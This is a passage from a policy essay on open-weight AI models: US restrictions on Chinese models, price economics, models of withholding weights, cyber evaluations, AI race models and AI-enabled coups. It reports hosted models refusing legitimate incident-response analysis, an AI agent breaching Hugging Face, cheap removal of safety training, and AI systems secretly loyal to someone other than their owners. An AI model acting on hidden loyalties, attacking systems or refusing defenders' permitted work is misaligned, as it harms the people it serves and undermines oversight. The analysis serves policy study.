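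The administration backed away from a ban on private companies' use of Chinese models. By August it was concentrating on making American models more competitive, and its new AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation, did not restrict open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The letters probably contributed to this, and diplomacy may have too, since people in the industry did not expect tough measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

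Congress was considering wider limits. Two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, so an American company could lose its government customers for using a Chinese model in its product. The Senate's draft of the next defence budget law would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and to models that others had substantially derived from theirs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that both were still proposals in mid-October and that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. By then the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate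 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The House committees made 12 recommendations on 20 November, including an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the models inside each AI product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The recommendations do not amount to a general ban. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

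Distillation drew a stronger response. In September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The six probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In October Anthropic described new defences. It stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, looked for patterns of bulk copying, and limited, charged or banned suspicious accounts. Zhou reports that Anthropic estimates these steps cut the reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic lost some revenue as a result and risked disrupting legitimate customers.

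Such defences are better targeted than a ban on use because they affect the copier without affecting an American startup's software. Still, a 99 percent fall in copied reasoning may reduce the benefit to Chinese laboratories by less than that, because they already have the earlier answers and can turn to American providers with weaker defences. Anthropic asked other companies to adopt similar measures for that reason.

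### How a free model limits prices

A published model has no licence fee for most users, but running it still costs money. Several hosts can offer the same weights, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of the computing. This puts a ceiling on what the provider of a closed model can charge for similar work. The highest price that keeps a customer from leaving is roughly

P = c + q + S ÷ V

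where c is the cost of running the open model per million tokens, q is what its poorer answers cost the customer per million tokens, S is the one-off cost of switching, and V is the number of millions of tokens over which the customer spreads that cost.

Take a company that will use 20 billion tokens over two years, or 20,000 million. Suppose that the open model costs $2 per million to run, that checking its weaker answers costs another $1, and that engineers would need $60,000 to adapt and test the company's software. All these figures are invented. The ceiling is

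2 + 1 + 60,000 ÷ 20,000 = $6 per million.

A provider charging $10 would receive $200,000 over the two years if the customer stayed. Switching would cost the customer $120,000 in total, so the provider has to charge less than $6 to keep the customer. The customer then saves at least $80,000 without using the Chinese model.

If the government bans that model and the best remaining open alternative costs $4 to run, the ceiling rises to $8. The same customer could then pay up to $40,000 more over two years, though the increase might be smaller if closed providers compete hard with each other. Without any open alternative, that competition would be the only limit on the price.

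The ceiling is much higher for small customers. At a tenth of the volume, switching costs $30 per million tokens and the ceiling is $33. Small customers mainly benefit when providers publish one price for everybody and set it low enough to keep large customers. A startup that buys through a service like OpenRouter can switch models almost for free, which lowers its ceiling to about $3. This helps explain why startups organised first.

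Open-weight models limit what other providers can charge only for work the open models can do well enough, so a ban would raise prices mostly for routine jobs. According to Fortune (2026), the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are much cheaper.

In *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Tang (2026) makes the same economic argument, that limits on Chinese models would strengthen the largest American companies and give them less reason to cut prices. China benefits if Americans believe this, but the argument holds no matter who makes it.

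Supporters of restrictions reply that today's prices are artificially low. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers are losing heavily and depend on state investment and subsidised computing. If low prices drive American open-model companies out of business, the surviving Chinese developers could charge more later. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company that gives away its weights will find it hard to recover its losses, because its old versions will compete with its new ones. Chinese competition could still harm American developers of open models. Reflection, one of the signatories, released its first open-weight model only in October 2026, and it can charge little while a free Chinese alternative is available.

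### Prices and adoption in practice

In an extreme case from January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1, about 27 times as much. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who studied data from OpenRouter in 2025, found that open models as a whole, including American ones, cost 87 percent less to use on average and reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance when they came out. Closed models still handled about 80 percent of the tokens.

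Many customers were thus paying several times more for a closed model. Some needed the better answers, and others presumably valued reliability or had not compared the models. In the formula, q and S were larger for these customers than the benchmark scores suggest.

Prices of closed models have fallen steeply too, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to competition from open-weight models. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025 and attributed the cut to more efficient computing. Closed providers also compete with each other. A convincing test would compare prices for tasks that open models do well with prices for tasks they do badly.

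The best open-weight models are fairly close in quality to the best closed ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the research group Epoch AI put them about four months behind in June 2026, and that this gap had held steady for half a year. The House investigation found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

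Some popular adoption figures are exaggerated. A letter that Senator Cotton's office published in July repeats an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. The number seems to go back to Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about startups that use open models, which he put at 20 to 30 percent of the total. That would make the share of all startups

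0.8 × 20 to 30 percent = 16 to 24 percent.

This is still a lot of companies, but a ban would disrupt far fewer of them than the larger figure implies.

### Scarce computing power

Open weights may do little to spread economic power if only a few companies own the hardware to run them. A startup that downloads Kimi K3 for free still has to rent chips, usually from one of a few large cloud companies, and most of those chips come from Nvidia. When chips are scarce, every host's costs go up. In the example above, a shortage that raised the cost of running the open model from $2 to $5 would lift the ceiling on the closed model's price from $6 to $9, a larger increase than the ban caused. The closed provider's costs would rise too, so much of the extra money would go to the owners and makers of chips, several of which signed the open letter.

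Training is even more concentrated. Users of open weights depend on another company to pay for the next model, and that company can change its mind, as Meta did in April. In July, White House adviser David Sacks described the leading closed laboratories as "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". They reached that position while free Chinese models were widely available.

The open letter partly accepts this argument, since it asks the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers. Open weights seem to limit prices for routine work without changing who can afford to build the best models. A ban would remove some of that price pressure without easing the chip shortage. A government worried about concentration would therefore also have to address access to computing power, for instance through public data centres or competition law.

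### China's policy on open weights

Chinese government policy supports open release. According to the House committees, China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Xi promoted openness in a speech on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release. Luong describes the commercial logic as a loop in which low prices attract users, who adapt and improve the models, and the better models attract more users.

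Yet Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights, just as American officials signalled action against Chinese companies. The House committees mention similar reports about China's most advanced models. China could still publish models that are good enough to win customers while holding back those with military value, much as the United States once sold weak encryption abroad and kept strong encryption at home.

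American companies might therefore lose access to future Chinese models even if the US government never bans them. Supporters of a ban can cite this as a reason to switch to other models early. Opponents can reply that a ban would make a possible future loss certain and immediate.

### Chip controls and the move to open release

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Most of the important Chinese open-weight models came later, so the controls could have helped cause them. Laboratories with few chips have a reason to publish their weights, since users can then run the models on their own hardware. Outside developers also contribute improvements that a laboratory would otherwise need time and computing power to find. Luong argues that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

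However, the practice began before the controls, as Zhipu and Tsinghua University released the weights of a large model, GLM-130B, in August 2022. Meta and the French company Mistral, which could buy all the chips they could afford, also published weights in 2023, mainly because giving a model away helps a company that is behind attract users. Chinese companies had another reason, because many foreign customers did not want to send their data to a service in China but would run a Chinese model themselves.

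Baidu, the Chinese search company, faced the same chip controls as its rivals but kept its main models closed until June 2025, when it published a family of them, five months after DeepSeek's success with R1. Competition explains that change better than the chip controls do, since they had been in place for almost three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave similar reasons for openness in a 2024 interview. He complained that the chip bans were his company's main problem, but he explained its openness as a way to attract talented people and earn respect.

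Chip controls probably made open release more attractive to Chinese companies that had already begun it, and may have led some to keep releasing open models for longer. The controls also pushed developers towards Chinese hardware. Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central. If Chinese companies had been able to buy every chip they wanted, they might have released fewer open models, but they would also have had the computing power to train stronger models and sell hosted access to them worldwide. American companies would then have faced a different and perhaps more dangerous competitor.

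## Who is delayed when model weights are withheld

Withholding a model's weights delays only the people who can't get something similar another way. An intelligence agency might steal the weights, copy the model through distillation or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's IT department has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically to compare ways of releasing an AI that could help both attackers and defenders. Its numbers are illustrative, so a government can't base a decision on them, but the paper helps identify the facts the government would need.

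### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides potential users of a powerful AI model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack these means, and become a problem when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many programmers and organisations that look after software and networks.

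The developer has four options. It can keep the weights and decide who may use the model, which is called controlled access. It can give selected defenders the model early and publish the weights after a set time, which is called a defender-first window. It can also publish the weights at once, either with default safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or with hardly any. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards. The safeguards still stop some opportunists, but also hinder some legitimate users.

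### How much access each group loses

Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random delay. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in any short period stays the same throughout the search. This rate is λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders, and the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft and a foreign release, its overall rate is the sum of their rates. In the baseline example, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43.

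To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time during which each has access, counting later time for less. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, a day of access a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as a day of access today. A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has discounted access of

∫ e^(−ρt) dt, from T to infinity, = e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ.

T is random, so the next step is to average e^(−ρT) over all the possible waits, which gives λ ÷ (λ + ρ). Average discounted access is therefore

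A = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Under restriction, adversaries have 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, discounted years of access, and defenders have 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. If the developer published the weights at once, both groups would have 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86. Defenders therefore lose 0.95 discounted years to restriction, while adversaries lose only 0.77. Access under restriction (A) rises with the rate at which a group finds substitutes (λ), so the group that finds them faster always has more access.

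### Why this is not enough to justify release

Restriction still removes more than a quarter of the adversaries' discounted access in this example. A government might accept a longer delay for defenders in return, especially if adversaries can do more harm with a month of access than defenders can prevent in the same month.

Opportunistic attackers are a bigger problem for the case for release. After one year of restriction, adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Publishing the weights gives everyone access, so adversaries gain 39 percentage points and defenders gain 50. But opportunists who would never have found a substitute gain almost 100.

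The capability may also be more useful to one group than to another. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

In a simplified version of the model, there can be a tipping point. Suppose that adversaries could never find a substitute, so that publishing the weights would do more harm than good. Let θ be that net loss as a share of all the harm that adversaries would do with immediate access. If θ is between 0 and 1, publishing becomes the better policy once λS is greater than

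ρθ ÷ (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.6 (an invented figure), the tipping point is 0.525, so a government should publish the weights if adversaries would take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, it should publish them only if adversaries would take less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunists would do so much damage, the developer should withhold the weights however quickly adversaries can find a substitute.

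### A head start for selected defenders

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders have their protection running before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

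Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λS = 4) and the window lasts one year. The chance of a real head start is then

0.5 ÷ 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 11 percent.

A longer window would hardly help, because even an unlimited one succeeds only one time in nine. In the baseline case, defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, and a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than to a date.

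A realistic estimate of μ must include the time people take to install updates, as well as the time developers take to write fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to pass AI-discovered flaws to the people who can fix them, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly they do so.

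### Which policy wins

Commey's comparison of all four policies also includes the benefits of wider access, such as privacy and competition, and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. With the baseline figures, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. The best window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length isn't a recommendation.

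Commey then recalculated the result for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. These percentages describe the combinations Commey chose to test and are not probabilities. They change a lot within the chosen ranges.

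| Input | Controlled access wins when the input is in the lowest quarter of its range | Controlled access wins when it is in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off losses from controlled access itself, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

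The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more here than which side finds substitutes faster. The results also depend heavily on the choice of ranges. Controlled access won only 7.7 percent of the time when Commey narrowed them, but 32.3 percent when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 percent.

Even the widest ranges leave out the disasters that most worry supporters of restriction. The permanent loss from publishing a safeguarded model is 0.38 welfare units in the baseline and never more than 0.90. Quadrupling the baseline loss and changing nothing else would make controlled access the best policy. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic would probably choose an even larger loss.

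The model also leaves out how adversaries react to being restricted, which matters in the historical cases. In the model, adversaries can spend more to find a substitute sooner, but a restriction doesn't make them try harder or lead countries to form coalitions against it. If a restriction did provoke a rival programme, the policy itself would raise λS.

### How soon open models catch up

The time open models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how soon substitutes appear. Epoch AI estimates four months, up from three in an earlier version, and both estimates come from an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put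 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

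*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on a longer simulated attack it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. It also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

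Open models can also make attacks much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an opportunist can afford many attempts.

The gap also depends on the task. In the joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 never completed the browser attacks, but it completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two strongest closed models completed the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, six and seven times. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

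The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. It was therefore already an adequate substitute for closed models in such attacks, but not for breaking into an up-to-date browser. The simulated network had no active defenders. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

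### Substitutes that help both sides

When a foreign company publishes a model's weights, defenders can download them as well as adversaries, so a four-month lag, or a rate of 3 a year, should not be used for λS alone. If foreign open models add 3 to both of Commey's baseline rates, λS becomes 3.95 and λD becomes 3.70, and discounted access under restriction rises to 2.62 years for adversaries and 2.61 for defenders. An American developer that withheld its weights would then delay both groups only a little, and by nearly the same amount.

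Assuming a constant rate may also overstate the chance of early substitution. At a rate of 3 a year, adversaries have a 22 percent chance of finding a substitute in the first month. Theft could happen at any time, but if their only route is a foreign model that reliably arrives after four months, the first-month chance is close to zero. A short defender-first window is then worth more than Commey's formula implies.

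The difference between the groups returns if defenders can't use the foreign model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A state can get these much more easily than a hospital, though a hospital could rent access from a company that hosts the model. A general American ban on Chinese models would reduce λD, because law-abiding defenders would stop using them, but would hardly affect λS.

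Defenders can also have trouble with hosted models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Staff at Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, as Commey recounts. One incident can't show how often this happens. Providers could solve the problem without publishing weights, for example by giving identified incident responders a version that refuses less.

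### Removing dangerous skills before release

A developer can also try to publish a model that is good at most tasks but worse at dangerous ones, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to a Reuters report summarised in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, while a version without these measures scored 90.5 percent.

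The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored only 33 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the new model would have gained 57.5 points without filtering. Filtering took away about a sixth of that gain. A model that becomes much better at programming apparently becomes better at hacking too, even when it is trained on less material about hacking. The new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so filtering the later training data probably could not remove what the base had already learned.

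Filtering material out of a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Gomes notes that British government researchers found a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove such refusals. Restoring a missing skill requires supplying the missing material. A state with its own hackers probably has plenty of it, so filtering mainly slows down opportunists. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need the same skill to test their own software.

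Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It may also have been preparing for new rules in China, which a week earlier had proposed a ban on exporting technology that generates malware with AI and limits on tools that find software flaws automatically.

### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative makes risks harder to see and may not reduce them. Employees turn to unapproved tools, organisations become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and some users move to suppliers that Western regulators can't reach. Gomes expects a better result if governments offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, because more people would stay on services where someone can check what they do.

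Some of Gomes's evidence comes from export controls on chips. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but neither measures how much activity became less visible overall. The employees were using public AI tools, and if a tool is a hosted service, its provider can still see the requests even if the employer can't.

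The argument that restrictions push users towards unmonitored models is stronger against cutting off hosted models than against withholding weights. The June order against Anthropic could have pushed foreign users from a monitored service to a downloaded model. But if a developer withholds its weights, some people who would have run the model privately will use the monitored service instead, where their activity is easier to see. Others will download a Chinese model, but the American developer would not have seen their activity if they had run its own model privately either.

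Gomes would rather let weights spread and build the checks into hardware. Chips would prove cryptographically what they were running, and governments would limit how much computing anyone could do without such proof. This could catch large-scale misuse even if the user had removed a model's safeguards. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the feature would remain in use for some time and that the checks could threaten civil liberties. The checks would probably also miss small models on ordinary computers.

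### Withholding only the most capable models

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose keeping weights private only for frontier models. Small models for education would have open weights and be available to anyone anonymously. More capable models for research and business would have identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as the models become more capable, though some could still have open weights. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and all use would be recorded.

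Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of these ratings would determine the level of access. A system of modest ability could therefore face the strictest limits if it can act for long periods without supervision.

They mainly argue that testing a model before publication is weak evidence about the versions other people will make from it. Researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and anyone can upload an altered model for others to download. This also casts doubt on Commey's baseline assumption that safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, because an opportunist who doesn't know how to remove them can use a copy that someone else has published without them.

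Toh and Jain admit that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers in other countries would publish anyway. They expect the plan to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to stop it. In Commey's terms, they want to reduce λS, and a reduction can be worthwhile even if λS never reaches zero.

Toh and Jain disagree with Gomes less than it seems, because Gomes worries most about countries that can't train their own models, and the small models these countries can run on ordinary servers would mostly stay open under Toh and Jain's plan. A model that needs 64 specialised chips is also much harder to run in secret than one that fits on a laptop. This advantage fades with time, though. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two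 years to October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) also opposes limits on the most capable open models. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues that such limits would force businesses and public agencies to rent the best AI from a few companies without being able to inspect or adapt it. Others can also prevent harm, Brooks argues, such as suppliers of materials that could be used to make biological weapons. Brooks would therefore restrict a model only when there is strong evidence of a serious risk that nobody can reduce in another way with fewer drawbacks.

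Even an open model can now sometimes carry out a whole simulated attack on a company, so Brooks's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" no longer holds for hacking. The argument about dependence does not rely on that claim and is still sound.

Brooks would accept mandatory independent tests before release, and Özcan and colleagues would open a model once there was credible evidence that its developers and others could manage the risks. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would publish the weights, whereas Toh and Jain would give the model the narrowest access allowed at its level, or treat it as belonging to the level above, until the developer supplied better evidence. Toh and Jain's approach is safer for abilities that could kill many people, but Brooks's makes more sense when the likely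 harm is limited and repairable.

Developers are poorly placed to make this decision. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access profits from withholding its weights even if doing so protects nobody. A company that wants to undercut a competitor may publish too readily, because misuse harms other people. Toh and Jain would therefore have independent bodies set the levels.

Those bodies would have to decide whether the top level means the best models of the day or any model with a certain dangerous ability. If it means the best models, regulators would stop restricting an ability once newer models surpassed it, even if defenders had done nothing in the meantime. If it means a fixed ability, the number of restricted models would grow every year. Toh and Jain prefer tests of dangerous abilities, which is closer to the second approach. Kimi K3.1 Pro might already fail such a test,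 but Moonshot, a Chinese company, promised to publish its weights by 4 November, and no American regulator had the power to stop it.

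## Giving one developer the lead: safety and concentrated power

Developers that keep their weights private can still race each other. Each may cut its safety tests short to release a model first, reasoning that a less careful competitor would otherwise win. A government could try to slow the race by giving one trusted developer a protected lead, but that developer would then have abilities that nobody else could match or check.

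### A model of the race

A short mathematical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives perhaps the clearest argument for a single leader. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

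c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1 ÷ n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse ÷ μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε ÷ n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

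s = μ ÷ (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. For two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the lead decides everything. Say the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the second team holds back, the leader wins and the second team gets s(1 − e) on average. These two outcomes are equally good for the second team when

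s = Δ ÷ e.

The leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent when the lead is 0.2 and 10 percent when it is 0.9. A government that widens a developer's lead therefore lets it take more care. This doesn't require a monopoly, because in the model a leader that is far enough ahead can choose complete safety while its competitors are still in the race.

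In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
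| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. The risk is also always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with the importance of skill relative to precautions set at μ = 10 and enmity at e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent.

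### What the result depends on

This model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a slower team could release a dangerous AI six months later, a careful leader could prevent a disaster only by using its lead to stop that team or prepare for its AI. The model also assumes that skipping precautions always makes a team faster and that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a delay. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very powerful AI would be completely safe.

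The model's most important omission is what the winner does with its AI. Armstrong and colleagues measure danger only as the chance of an AI disaster, so a developer that built a reliable AI and used it to take over a country would count as a success. The model can show why a lead might make AI safer, but not whether that benefit outweighs the danger of the leader's power.

Newer models partly support the argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. It also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. They find it harder to hold back together when they can't see each other's capabilities, whereas Armstrong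 and colleagues found ignorance to be safer. The results probably differ because firms in a long race can reward each other for restraint, but only if each knows what the other is doing.

In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that people chose it partly because they feared falling behind, and recommended reducing competitive pressure. However, every pair competed under the same rules apart from the maximum risk, so the experiment could not show how much more careful people would be with a protected lead or no competitor.

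### One project instead of several

Some proposals would go further and merge the leading companies' work into one government-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful task that people can. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to AGI, compares this with keeping several projects.

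Merging would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project could still compete with each other. Forethought thinks the improvement might be modest, because governments can also regulate a race between companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. The race model includes none of these effects, so competition in it can only reduce safety.

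The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling American chips could increase the US lead and give the project time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But a large project might be slow and bureaucratic, and less competition might mean fewer new ideas. Forethought also points out that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause it. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, because the lead helps only if leaders are willing to use it to pause.

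Security could also improve or worsen. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government's security agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller companies combined.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public, whereas competing companies have to offer customers more for less. And it would become closer to the government, if only because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Officials could write rules to limit these effects, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a future government or the project itself could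 abandon those rules, while a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers to survive.

Forethought's best guess was that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stressed its uncertainty. Centralising would also be harder to reverse than competition. A government could still merge several companies if the race between them became too dangerous, but it would find it much harder to break up a project that already controlled the world's most powerful AI.

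### How a hidden loyalty could lead to a coup

In an extreme case, the people who control the leading AI could use it to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three ways advanced AI would make this easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build AI systems that appear to serve their owners but are secretly loyal to someone else. A few people could also have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

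One of Forethought's routes combines these and runs roughly as follows:

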